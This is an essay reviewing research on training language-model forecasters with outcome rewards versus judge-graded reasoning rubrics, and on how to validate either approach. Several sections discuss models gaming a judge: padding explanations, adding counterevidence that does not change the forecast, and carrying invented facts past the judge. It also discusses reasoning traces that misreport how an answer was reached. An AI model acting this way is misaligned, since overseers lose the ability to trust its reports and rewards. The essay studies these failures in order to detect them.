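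Models that are equally accurate can differ greatly in the quality of their reasoning. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that each solved 63.6% of the problems in a mathematics test. A judge model graded the traces in which each model was most confident, and the scores differed by 16.5 points out of 100. Another model, Phi-4-Reasoning, wrote worse reasoning when it was more confident. Its score fell from 81.5 on the more confident half of its traces to 69.7 on the most confident tenth, although 79.3% of the answers in that tenth were correct.

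### Judging reasoning when the outcome is known

The judge used by Pathak and colleagues sees the correct answer along with the trace. This may help it find mistakes in mathematics, where a wrong answer proves that the reasoning failed somewhere. But a 20% forecast can be well reasoned even if the event happens, and a judge that knows the outcome may grade it unfairly.

People make this mistake even when they know they shouldn't. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of other people's medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. In one case, a surgeon's patient could gain several years of life from a heart operation that killed 8% of those who had it. Some students read that the operation had succeeded, and others read that the patient had died.

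The students had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so they could learn nothing from the result about whether the choice had been reasonable. They still rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Those who were asked said that results should not affect such ratings, but results did affect theirs. Baron and Hershey suggest that knowing the result makes the arguments for one side more prominent. The reference graphs built by Chi and colleagues could be biased in the same way, because the agents that choose the key events are given the outcome to explain.

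A judge with outcome bias would undermine the purpose of a reward based on reasoning. Suppose two rollouts give equally sound arguments for 30% and 50% on the same question. If the event happened and the judge has that information, it may rate the argument for 50% higher, so the grade would partly reward luck, as the outcome reward does. Hiding the outcome from the judge prevents this if the judge model hasn't already learned it in training.

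### Does the written reasoning produce the forecast?

A judge can grade only what the model wrote. *RFEval* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the reasoning and the answer take consistent positions and changing the reasoning can change the answer. A trace can meet the first condition but not the second. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) explains that a consistent trace could reflect step-by-step reasoning or be an explanation written after the fact, so researchers have to intervene to tell which it is.

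For instance, the trace on Norland's health minister might read, "Ministers rarely leave in any given month, but her party has withdrawn its support, so the risk is much higher." The model then answers 40%. A researcher could change the second clause to say that her party still supports her, remove the conclusion and let the model continue. If the model still answers 40%, that clause probably did not determine the forecast. The test is less reliable if the original news article is still in the prompt, because the model may base its answer on the article instead of the edited clause.

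*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a large test of this kind on general questions. The researchers inserted a hint into the reasoning of three open models and measured how often the responses still contained an expected element. They sampled 100 responses per query for 50 queries, with and without hints, for a total of 45,000 responses. According to the title, the traces influenced the outputs, but the models did not acknowledge it. A model's account of its reasons can therefore be unreliable even when the trace affects its answer.

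The closest test in forecasting is in *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that forecasts numerical series such as electricity demand, traffic and solar power. A language model reads the past data and a description of an event, writes its reasoning and ends with an instruction, for example that the peak will stay well below its usual level. A second model, built for numerical forecasting, uses the language model's internal representation of this text to produce the forecast.

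Zhang and colleagues replaced the sentence about the size of the peak with each of five statements in turn, ranging from "only a small fraction" of the usual high level to well above it. They kept everything else the same and generated a new forecast each time. The average rank correlation between the statements and the forecast peaks was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In 97.0% of cases, the highest statement produced a higher peak than the lowest, compared with 50% by chance.

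These results show that the instruction influences the forecast, but they don't show that the reasoning does. The edit changed the conclusion but not the argument for it, and the forecast followed the new conclusion, which the argument didn't support. In the minister example, this would be like changing "so the risk is about 40%" to "so the risk is about 10%" and finding that the model then answers 10%.

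The test also used instructions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 rather than by the system itself. Zhang and colleagues had trained the numerical model to use such text, so some influence was to be expected. An ordinary language model that forecasts an election might be influenced differently by its own reasoning trace.

Zhang and colleagues also had a judge model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the system's reasoning matched its forecasts. The average was 3.26, compared with 2.53 when they paired each forecast with the reasoning for a different one. The reasoning was therefore related to the forecast, but often only loosely. A version trained without reasoning had about 6% higher forecasting error, so learning to reason helped somewhat.

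Training on outcomes may weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and its answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made reasoning traces 10 to 14 points less faithful without reducing accuracy. It also cites measurements on 12 open models, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training than on size. Neither result comes from forecasting, but rewarding forecasts by outcome also does not directly reward faithful traces.

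Unfaithful traces are probably harder to detect in forecasting than in mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that a checker can find some of them in mathematics by testing whether the steps are logically consistent, but forecasting has no single correct line of reasoning to compare with. Their models wrote plausible arguments for outcomes they had apparently memorised, so a plausible trace is weak evidence that a model used that reasoning to reach its forecast.

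### Holding people accountable for process or outcome

Experiments with people can more directly compare rewarding good reasoning with rewarding good results. Earlier behavioural research had suggested that holding people accountable for their results worsens their judgment, perhaps because they become defensive about past choices. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues tested this over a longer period in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017).

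One study randomly assigned more than a thousand participants in a ten-month forecasting tournament to four groups. One group was accountable for the accuracy of its forecasts, another for the quality of its thinking, a third for both, and a control group for neither. The accountable forecasters were more accurate than the control group. The group accountable only for accuracy did better than the group accountable only for its thinking, and the gap between them grew over time.

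This is evidence against the view that rewarding results mainly encourages bad habits. Forecasters who could choose their own methods seem to have learned from their results, even though luck affected each result. Rules about good thinking may also have held some people back on questions the rules didn't fit.

The comparison with language models is limited, because a person who gives a sensible 20% forecast for an event that then happens can recognise bad luck and keep using the same method. GRPO can't distinguish bad luck from a bad method on a single question. People also have reasons to keep their explanations honest, such as their reputation among other forecasters, that a model trained only on outcomes lacks.

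Accountability for thinking led participants to share knowledge more effectively, and people who read what they wrote made more accurate forecasts. Participants accountable for both accuracy and thinking were more accurate than those accountable only for thinking, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy. If the same holds for language models, a reward for the quality of the reasoning could be worth adding to help the people and other models that use the explanations, even where an outcome reward alone produces the more accurate forecaster.

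## Training on graded reasoning instead of outcomes

When the reward grades reasoning, a model can get full credit for a sensible 20% forecast even if the event then happens. The reward depends on the judge being right instead of on luck. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes the most detailed attempt in forecasting, DeepForecaster, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters whose judge never sees an outcome.

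### How the judge scores a segment

DeepForecaster researches a question in segments. At the end of each segment, it writes a belief state containing its current probabilities and the reasons for them, its evidence, a summary of its searches and a list of things still to check. The software then deletes the pages the model has read, and the next segment starts with only the question and the belief state.

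In a published example, a model forecast whether the soup company Campbell's would report quarterly earnings above $0.39 a share. An early search result gave a "whisper number" of $0.39, which the model took for an estimate of Campbell's earnings. By the next segment, the model had noted in its belief state that the figure was unreliable because it came from a general page. An outcome reward would reinforce this correction only if it led to a better forecast, but a judge can reward the correction directly.

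The judge model, GLM-5.2, scores each segment on five dimensions, which are search, evidence, inference, probability and history (the quality of the belief state). It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of a dimension's three criteria. Dividing the dimension's total by six gives a score between 0 and 1, and the segment's reward is the average of the five scores.

Suppose the model is forecasting whether Norland's health minister will leave office before 1 June, and its belief state puts the chance at 4%. In the next segment, it finds a broadcaster's report that her party has withdrawn its support. Two newspapers repeat the report, and the model counts them as separate confirmation. It notes that 40% of ministers in this position have left office, raises its forecast to 40% and updates the belief state. It doesn't check whether the prime minister still backs her. A judge might score the segment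 like this:

| Dimension | Criteria | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Seeks facts that could change the forecast; covers the main unknowns; stops when results repeat | 2, 1, 2 | 0.83 |
| Evidence | Relies on identifiable sources; checks that they are current and relevant; doesn't count one report twice | 2, 2, 0 | 0.67 |
| Inference | Separates facts from assumptions; considers counterevidence; explains how the outcome could come about | 2, 0, 2 | 0.67 |
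| Probability | Follows the balance of evidence; has a basis such as a base rate or market price; changes in proportion to new evidence | 2, 2, 2 | 1.00 |
| History | Records the evidence accurately; keeps conflicts and doubts; gives the next segment what it needs | 2, 1, 2 | 0.83 |

The reward is 0.80 whether the minister stays or leaves. With one minus the Brier score as the reward, the same forecast would earn 0.84 if she stayed and 0.64 if she left.

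For serious violations, a gate overrides the average and sets the reward to −1, however good the rest of the work is. The gate would apply if the belief state included the claim that the prime minister had asked her to resign when no source had reported this. It also applies to using a leaked outcome, drifting to a different event or date, distorting the belief state, and giving invalid probabilities.

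The gate can affect the update more than score differences among valid segments do. Suppose three valid segments score 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and a fourth scores −1 for violating the gate. The average is 0.35, so the valid segments have advantages of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and the fourth has −1.35. The update strongly discourages the violation but hardly distinguishes between the valid segments.

Only a fifth of the ordinary score concerns the probability. Suppose another rollout does the same research but answers 60%, and the judge takes off two points because the evidence doesn't justify a number that high. Its reward is 0.73. A rollout that gives the correct 40% but loses two points for an untidy belief state also gets 0.73, although its expected Brier score is better by 0.04.

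### What the training achieved

DeepForecaster's developers first trained the model to imitate example rollouts on 1,646 questions. GLM-5.2 had checked the rollouts for invented facts and other errors, but the developers didn't select them by whether the forecasts were right. They then trained the model with the rubric reward on 680 questions, using four rollouts per question.

None of these questions had resolved at the time, so no answers could leak, and the rewards didn't have to wait for outcomes, unlike in the live system that Han and colleagues built. If the reward doesn't depend on who wins an election, a lucky bet on the winner also can't earn hundreds of rewards at once.

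The developers tested the models on live ForecastBench questions and on Polymarket questions due to resolve within days. They also trained versions in a plain harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages what it can see). In this setup, the model keeps all its search results in one growing text and gets a single rubric score for the whole rollout. The table gives the Brier scores. Two of the Polymarket figures are calculated from the reported gap between the model and the market.

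| Version | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harness, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Plain harness, rubric reward with PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Plain harness, rubric reward with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Belief-state harness, untrained | – | 0.193 |
| Belief-state harness, trained on examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| The same, then rubric reward with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
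| The same, then rubric reward with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

The best result is the improvement from 0.192 to 0.151 on ForecastBench. The PPO version also beat much larger models there, including Kimi K2.6 (0.175) and GPT-5.5 (0.184), although those models used the plain harness.

Both tests are small. If the questions are independent and the difference between two versions' scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average difference is 0.013 for ForecastBench's 229 questions and 0.018 for Polymarket's 126. PPO's gain of 0.041 on ForecastBench is about three standard errors, but its gain of 0.015 on Polymarket is less than one. GRPO's gains of 0.016 and 0.002 could both be luck. The ForecastBench questions came from a single release, and some of their outcomes probably depend on the same weather or the same markets. If the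 questions fell into clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between the score differences within each cluster, PPO's gain on ForecastBench would be a little over two standard errors.

The step that helped most also differed between the tests. The rubric reward accounts for almost nine tenths of the improvement from the untrained model to the PPO version on ForecastBench, but only a fifth on Polymarket, where the rest came from the new harness and the example rollouts.

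The developers conclude that dividing the research into segments makes the rubric reward more effective. The PPO results support this: in the plain harness, PPO gained almost nothing on ForecastBench and got worse on Polymarket. But GRPO improved at least as much in the plain harness as in the new one. The plain-harness versions also skipped the example rollouts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the rollouts.

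The main ablation has no forecaster trained on outcomes in the same harness, which is a more serious gap for comparing the two kinds of reward. The ablation suggests that training on graded reasoning can improve a forecaster, but training on the same rollouts scored by outcome might have improved it just as much.

Much of the gain from PPO may come from better calibration. On Polymarket, the model was on the right side of 50% for 98 questions before rubric training and 97 after, yet its Brier score improved. All 26 of its forecasts with at least 90% confidence were correct. A recalibrated version of the starting model might have matched the trained model, as happened with the outcome-trained models that Dai and colleagues tested, but the developers don't report that comparison.

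Market prices could be another source of improvement. The judge accepts a market price as a basis for a probability, and DeepForecaster can look prices up. One question was whether a character would say "leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. The GRPO version began at 4% because the word is uncommon. It then learned that a main character was half leprechaun, found that Polymarket traders thought yes was likely, and raised its forecast to 95%. A character did say the word. Using the price was reasonable, but a model could score well on such questions by learning to find prices and stay close to them.

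### What the rubric would have to measure

The developers also prove a theorem about when a judge's score is a better training signal than the outcome. Let R be the final reward, such as one minus the Brier score. Let V(k) be the expected value of R given everything the model has seen and written before segment k. The ideal score for that segment is

V(k + 1) − V(k),

which is the amount by which the segment changes the expected final reward. If the judge gives exactly this score, the average update is the same as with the outcome reward, but the update for each segment is less noisy because later luck doesn't affect it. For example, if 40% is the right forecast for the minister, the outcome reward will be either 0.84 or 0.64. The ideal score uses the average, 0.76, in both cases.

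However, this ideal score can be negative for good reasoning. Before the segment about the minister, the model forecast 4%, the base rate for ministers, and its expected final reward was 0.96. After the segment, it forecast a well-supported 40%, but its expected reward fell to 0.76 because the outcome had become less certain. The ideal score is therefore −0.20, while the rubric gave the segment 0.80.

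Checking on ministers still raises the expected reward under the ideal score, by about 0.0013 per check if one minister in a hundred has lost her party's support. The many checks that find nothing wrong get slightly positive scores, which together outweigh the occasional large negative one.

To award the ideal score, a judge would have to accurately estimate the event's probability before and after each segment, yet the instructions to DeepForecaster's judge forbid it from making a forecast. The developers present the ideal score only as a theoretical target. They show that training on an imperfect judge's scores can still produce better updates than training on outcomes if the error the judge introduces is smaller than the reduction in noise, but they don't report a measurement of that error.

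The outcome reward becomes more useful relative to graded reasoning as the number of training questions grows, because the noise in outcomes averages out but a judge's consistent mistakes don't. Suppose careful rollouts have an expected Brier score 0.02 better than fluent but careless ones, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. An outcome reward needs about 400 independent questions to show the difference at two standard errors. If the judge consistently scores the fluent rollouts 0.03 higher, training on more questions only reinforces careless reasoning.

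On the same assumptions, the noise in an outcome-based comparison falls to about 0.008 over 680 independent questions and 0.0006 over 100,000. A judge with a consistent error of 0.005 on the Brier score's scale would therefore be more accurate than the outcome-based comparison for a training set as small as DeepForecaster's, but less accurate for the largest set that Turtel and colleagues used. If the questions were correlated, the judge would remain more accurate up to a larger training set size.

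### A direct comparison in mathematics

The forecasting results don't compare these two kinds of reward, but a study in mathematics does. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model in two ways on the same roughly 9,000 problems, keeping all other settings unchanged. One version received a reward for each correct answer, and the other received a rubric score from 0 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a separate rubric for each problem, and a small judge model learned to apply them.

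A "miracle step" is a sudden jump to the correct answer without a valid derivation. Mang and colleagues suspected that the outcome-trained model was recalling these answers from its original training, so they made it answer without any reasoning. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems where it had reached the correct answer through other kinds of faulty reasoning. If the model remembered these answers, the outcome reward was reinforcing a form of leakage.

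With the rubric reward, the number of miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Mang and colleagues also gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem in a 2024 competition. The rubric reward raised the share of problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution from 26.7% to 62.6%.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the small judge and checked the final solutions, so the improvement might partly reflect Gemini's biases. But human checks found no sign of bias toward the rubric-trained model. That model also gave more correct final answers, a measure that doesn't depend on a judge's judgment.

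This is good evidence that grading the reasoning can work better than grading the answer, but the method depends on features of mathematics that forecasting lacks. Mang and colleagues removed problems that Gemini itself had answered incorrectly, so the model writing each rubric could at least reach the right answer. Nobody can run that check on a forecasting question whose outcome is unknown. Two careful rollouts with forecasts of 30% and 45% may also both get full marks under a forecasting rubric, although one could be much closer to the true probability.

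### Combining the two rewards

A developer can also use both rewards, as Turtel and colleagues did when they added a small bonus for good explanations to their outcome reward.

In 2025, a developer fine-tuned OpenAI's o4-mini with a reward based 60% on accuracy and 40% on reasoning. A system built on the fine-tuned model then competed in a Metaculus forecasting tournament, as did a simpler system built on the original o4-mini. On the 35 questions they shared, the fine-tuned system averaged 3.23 points and the simpler one averaged 4.16. The fine-tuned system did better on the nine numerical questions and worse on the 26 yes/no questions. The sample is small and the two systems also differed in design, so the result is weak evidence about the reward's effect.

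One of the model's mistakes shows what a reward for reasoning might encourage. The model was asked whether the Metaculus community's forecast about a change to US tax credits would rise above 5.7%. It cited analyses by several law firms, concluded that the law had already changed, and answered 74%. The community's forecast didn't rise above 5.7%. The model had good sources for the legal position, but the answer depended on whether other forecasters would notice within two weeks.

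The weights given to accuracy and reasoning can also misrepresent their effect on the reward. Suppose accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score, counts for 60% of the reward and the reasoning score counts for 40%. Correcting a ten-point error in the forecast improves expected accuracy by 0.01, which adds 0.006 to the reward. Raising the reasoning score from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.04, more than six times as much. The model may therefore gain more from improving its explanation than from improving its forecast, even though accuracy has the larger weight.

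*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in mathematics. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, while good reasoning adds at most 1, so a wrong answer can never earn more than a right one. The model writes its own criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding irrelevant detours, and another model checks which rollouts meet them. A criterion counts only if meeting it correlates with correct answers at more than 0.2 across several rollouts on the same problem. The method generally worked better than rewarding answers alone.

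On a single forecasting question, this filter would select criteria by luck. Suppose four rollouts consider the prime minister's support for the health minister and put the chance that she leaves at 20%, while four others ignore it and answer 50%. Considering that support would correlate perfectly with a better score if she stays and with a worse score if she leaves. A forecasting developer would therefore have to test each criterion across many questions.

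UniPat AI does something like this with its forecasting model, EchoZ-1.0. According to Machine Heart's *Echo*, a language model proposes rubrics for each subject area. The company then refines them to make the ranking of models by reasoning score match their ranking by forecasting results as closely as possible. The forecasting results are Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head results, as in chess. Outcomes therefore help to choose the criteria, which might then be used to judge a forecast long before its outcome is known.

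The search for rubrics can also produce lucky heuristics. UniPat's leaderboard has 12 models. If the search compares rankings of that length, a worthless rubric has roughly a 2.5% chance of reaching a rank correlation of at least 0.59. Among 100 worthless candidates, about two or three would look that good. A rubric might also match the ranking because the better forecasters write more polished explanations. Training another model to write that way might not improve its forecasts.

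EchoZ-1.0 led the leaderboard in March 2026 with a rating of 1034.2, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was only two points behind. Machine Heart also reports that EchoZ-1.0 had a better Brier score than the market on 63.2% of political forecasts. A high win rate doesn't require better forecasts overall, because it ignores the size of the errors, as do the ranked pairs that Turtel and colleagues used for training. The tests also took place within UniPat's own framework, according to the news site ohsem.me. None of these figures separates the effect of the rubrics from that of the rest of the system.

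### Can the judge be trusted?

A judge may reward writing that only sounds careful. In the example about the minister, the model could add a sentence saying that the prime minister might still support her. This could earn one or two points for counterevidence, equal to up to 0.07 of reward, without changing the forecast. To discourage this, DeepForecaster instructs the judge to cite evidence for every score and not to reward length, the number of searches or the use of the rubric's vocabulary.

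Even so, the model wrote more after rubric training. The average rollout grew from 41,400 tokens to 47,100 with PPO and 51,500 with GRPO. Some of the extra text may have been useful, but the GRPO version wrote the most and improved less than the PPO version.

The rubric-trained mathematics model wrote longer solutions too. Mang and colleagues argue that it wasn't padding them to raise its scores from the judge, because longer solutions were less likely to be correct (a correlation of −0.24). That correlation doesn't rule out padding, because hard problems need longer solutions and also produce more mistakes. It also doesn't show whether the judge gave longer solutions higher scores.

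The judge may also share the forecaster's mistakes. Spiro found that models from three companies all overestimated the chance of a yes outcome, so a judge from a different company may not correct such an error. Suppose the forecaster and the judge both believe that a certain kind of law passes 30% of the time, when the true figure is 15%. A forecast of 30% could then get full marks every time. An outcome reward would correct this error after enough questions. When Turtel and colleagues compared scoring rules, most of the gain came from correcting such errors.

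A judge doesn't need to be a better forecaster to catch an invented fact or a report counted twice. GLM-5.2 scored 0.174 on the Polymarket questions in the plain harness, while the PPO version it graded scored 0.147 in the belief-state harness (lower is better). The better harness may explain part of the difference, but a model can apparently become more accurate than its judge.

Longer training gives a model more opportunity to exploit the judge. Of the tested solutions that Mang and colleagues' small judge scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% had faulty reasoning. If such faults make full marks easier to get, training will reinforce them. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge stays fixed while the model changes. Sheng and colleagues have the model write new criteria throughout training, because a criterion that every rollout meets no longer distinguishes good reasoning from bad.

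DeepForecaster's judge can also miss invented facts carried over in the belief state. It checks new claims against the sources in the current segment, but it treats the inherited belief state as valid because the earlier pages are no longer available. If an invented fact gets past the judge once, later segments can rely on it without penalty. The published training run lasted only about 136 updates, and the PPO version included a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so the run is weak evidence of what longer training would do.

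Finally, a judge may penalise sound but unusual reasoning. Mang and colleagues wrote their rubrics to accept any valid method, but they warn that a fixed judge may still undervalue a new one. DeepForecaster's judge can give full marks for leaving a forecast unchanged when nothing important has happened, which protects a forecaster who stays with the base rate, but an original argument has less protection. Suppose a model cites a change to the recess calendar on the Norland parliament's website as evidence that a treaty vote will miss its deadline. A judge might treat the calendar as irrelevant and lower the score. An outcome reward would reinforce the use of such clues if they improved forecasts over many questions, even if every judge scored them poorly.

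## How either reward could be validated

An outcome reward can reinforce luck, and a rubric reward can reinforce whatever the judge scores highly. A better Brier score on new questions wouldn't show that either reward had taught sound forecasting, because learning the base rate also improves the score. The evidence would be more convincing if the trained model still beat its starting version after both were recalibrated in the same way, on questions that were still unresolved when training ended. Its forecasts should also change when important evidence changes, but not when only a trivial detail does.

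### Five versions of one model

One study could look for all of this by training five versions of the same model with the same tools, questions and computing budget.

| Version | What the reward depends on | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The forecast's Brier score | Tests learning from results |
| Rubric | A judge's score for the reasoning, with the outcome hidden | Tests learning from graded reasoning |
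| Mixture | Both | Tests whether each reward corrects the other's faults |
| Shuffled outcomes | The Brier score against another question's outcome | Shows what practice and base rates contribute |
| Shuffled rubric scores | The judge's score for another rollout on the same question | Shows what practice contributes |

The researchers should shuffle outcomes only among questions of the same kind, so that this control can learn how often ministers leave office but not how to use the news to forecast. All five versions should keep the ordinary penalty for failing to submit a forecast. Otherwise the controls might do worse only because they never learned to submit one.

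Running a judge model takes a lot of compute and checking an outcome takes almost none, so the study could compare the versions once with equal numbers of rollouts and once with equal total compute. It would also help to train on both a small and a large set, say 700 and 10,000 questions. The outcome reward should gain more from the larger set, because its noise averages out.

All five versions should use the same search service. In *ForecastGym*, Tao and colleagues found that switching services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the models they tested. Each version should therefore forecast once from the same recorded search results, to test how well it reads them, and once with its own searches.

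The trained versions should be compared with three baselines: the base rate for each kind of question, the starting model after recalibration, and the market price. Metaculus reports that one recalibration method, Platt scaling, improved bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016 on its own. The researchers should hide market prices from the models and block pages that show them. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model can otherwise match human forecasters by copying them. A model can be useful without beating the market. If the average of its forecast and the price is more accurate than the price alone, the forecast contains information that the price lacks.

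Paleka and colleagues describe the "gold standard" as forecasting unresolved questions and waiting for the answers. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate remembered answers from skill, no matter how many past questions are used. The study would therefore freeze all five versions when training ends and have them forecast questions that are still open. Six months later, the same frozen versions would forecast a new batch, which would expose heuristics that worked only during the training period.

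A final batch would cover subjects absent from the training questions. On such subjects, Igoe and colleagues' biology model kept much of its calibration but lost almost all of its discrimination. The batch could also include unfamiliar types of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks how well AI forecasters can handle conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

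### How many questions it would take

Suppose the study should detect a difference of 0.005 between two versions' Brier scores. A forecaster who always states the true probability has about that lead over one who is always seven points off. Suppose also that the difference between the two versions' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, which is what they would produce if their forecasts were 15 points apart on questions near 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent questions is

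(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.005² ≈ 7,060.

If the questions come in clusters of five and the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4 and the number rises to about 9,900.

| Brier difference to detect | Independent questions | Clusters of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7,060 | 9,900 |
| 0.01 | 1,770 | 2,470 |
| 0.02 | 440 | 620 |

The standard deviation, the correlation and the cluster size are assumptions, and a pilot study should measure them. If the standard deviation were 0.075, for instance, 1,770 independent questions would be enough to detect a difference of 0.005. Comparing four pairs of versions, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the extra tests, would raise the number of questions needed from 9,900 to about 14,000.

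Few sources could supply that many questions. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), reports that after 33 rounds of ForecastBench, no AI entry had answered more than 3,076 market questions that had resolved. Han and colleagues' live system could supply 9,900 in about a month, but those questions resolve the next day, and a single month's news would influence many of them. Spreading the forecasts over several months and including questions that take longer to resolve would take more time but give a better test.

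Training runs also differ by chance, and adding test questions doesn't remove this variation. Suppose the Brier scores of repeated runs with the same reward had a standard deviation of 0.003. With 9,900 questions and three runs per version, this variation would reduce the chance of detecting a difference of 0.005 from 80% to a little under 40%. The study would need more runs or a larger difference to detect.

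### Forecasts that should agree

Some tests don't require outcomes, so researchers can run them immediately, even on questions that won't resolve for decades. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that Norland's health minister will leave office by 1 June. In a separate conversation, it gives a 50% chance that she will still be in office then. These forecasts add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong.

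*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such conflicts by treating the forecasts as prices at which anyone can bet. The score is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. If a is the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For the minister, this comes to 0.0101, so the model narrowly fails, because the paper counts 0.01 or more as a failure. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. For example, forecasts of 50% and 45% score 0.0025 and pass, while forecasts of 1% and 94% score 0.022 and fail, although both pairs add up to 95% instead of 100%.

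The trader's profit also measures the accuracy that an inconsistent forecaster is certain to lose. The trader would bet until the prices for leaving and staying reached 55% and 45%. These corrected forecasts have a better total logarithmic score than the originals, by the same 0.0101, whether the minister leaves or stays. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that consistency on these checks also predicted forecast accuracy.

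A model can pass a consistency check without any forecasting skill. If the check is whether its probabilities for a question and its opposite add up to 100%, the model passes by answering 50% to both every time, or by answering 90% and 10% when the true probabilities are 40% and 60%. If training rewarded consistency, the model could learn to spot the word "not" and subtract its usual answer from 100%.

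Simple checks may also be too easy for current models. Yang and colleagues tested whether models assign consistent probabilities to the possible outcomes of a single event, for example by giving "above 4%" at least as high a probability as "above 5%". Most of the models did extremely well.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses a more demanding test. It checks for a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money, across a whole set of related events. Consistency varied considerably between recent models, and in experiments with gpt-oss-120b, asking about the events together seemed to improve it. The paper suggests using the measure as a training reward, since it is exact and needs no judge. The five-version study should not use it in training, because a measure the model has been trained on is a weaker test of what else it has learned.

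Making forecasts consistent by arithmetic alone can also make a good forecast worse. Suppose one rollout finds the report that the minister's party has withdrawn its support and gives a 40% chance that she leaves. Another misses the report and gives a 90% chance that she stays. The trader's correction would put the chance of her leaving at 21%, although 40% was right. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* describes a method that compares the reasoning traces behind conflicting forecasts before reconciling them, which could reveal the missed report. The method improved both consistency and accuracy, whereas the alternatives improved consistency but reduced accuracy.

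### Changing the evidence

A model that always states the base rate can pass the consistency checks, so the study must also test whether forecasts respond to evidence. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues had 12 models forecast the same events on successive dates. With research tools, the models' average Brier score (on a scale from 0 to 2) improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, but it hardly changed without tools. The largest improvements came when the models recorded the most new evidence.

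This is good evidence that the models use the news, but it can't identify which facts changed a forecast or whether the change was justified. An experiment could edit the recorded articles and keep everything else the same. In the minister example, the forecasts should look like this:

| Articles the model reads | Sound use of evidence | Base rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Her party has withdrawn its support | 40% | 4% |
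| The report is missing | 4% | 4% |
| Her party has renewed its support | Slightly below 4% | 4% |
| The original report, plus news that the ministry has moved offices | 40% | 4% |
| The original report, copied by two more newspapers | 40% | 4% |

The editors would have to make the same change in every article, or the model would be given contradictory articles instead of new evidence. Each version should also forecast several times, because its answers vary. If repeated forecasts on one question have a standard deviation of eight points, the difference between two averages of ten forecasts still has a standard error of about 3.6 points.

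These tests need far fewer questions than a comparison of Brier scores, because luck in the outcomes doesn't affect them. If responses to an edit have a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, about 440 questions are enough to detect an average change of two points.

The size of the change matters as well as its direction, since a model that jumped to 95% on reading about the party would be overreacting. Where similar past cases exist, the frequency of the outcome in them can supply a target, like the 40% here. Where they don't, experienced forecasters could estimate a reasonable range before they see the model's answer. The starting model should take the same tests, because it may already respond well. It may also react to trivial edits. Xu and colleagues note that some language model forecasters are sensitive to small changes in their input.

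If the version trained on real outcomes responded to the edits more appropriately than the version trained on shuffled outcomes, it would have learned something about using evidence from the outcomes. Showing that its written reasoning produced the forecast would also require editing the reasoning trace itself.

### Testing the rubric

A rubric is useful for training only if better scores correspond to better forecasting. A simple correlation between scores and accuracy is a poor test of this, because easy questions may raise both.

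A better test is whether the rubric score adds information to the forecast. Suppose that, among all forecasts near 20%, the events happen 20% of the time when the trace scored well but 35% of the time when it scored badly. The score then shows which forecasts to trust. Another test compares several rollouts on one question. Suppose three rollouts put the chance that the minister leaves at 40%, 10% and 4%, and the judge scores their reasoning at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. Their plain average is 18%, while an average weighted by the scores is about 25%, which is closer to the true 40%. If weighting improves the average across many new questions, the judge can tell better reasoning from worse.

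The judge should give its scores before the questions resolve, and the researchers should settle the rubric before they see the results. They should also compare the rubric with a much simpler measure, such as the length of the trace, because a rubric that predicts forecast accuracy no better than length does isn't measuring reasoning.

Researchers could also test whether the judge agrees with experts. Skilled forecasters would compare pairs of traces on the same question, without knowing the outcome or which model wrote which trace. If two experts prefer the same trace 75% of the time, a judge that agrees with them about as often is doing as well as can be expected. But polished writing can sway experts too, so the researchers should add traces with known faults, such as an invented quotation or one report counted twice. They should also rewrite some traces in plainer prose without changing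 the argument. A sound judge would lower its score for the faults but not for the plainer style.

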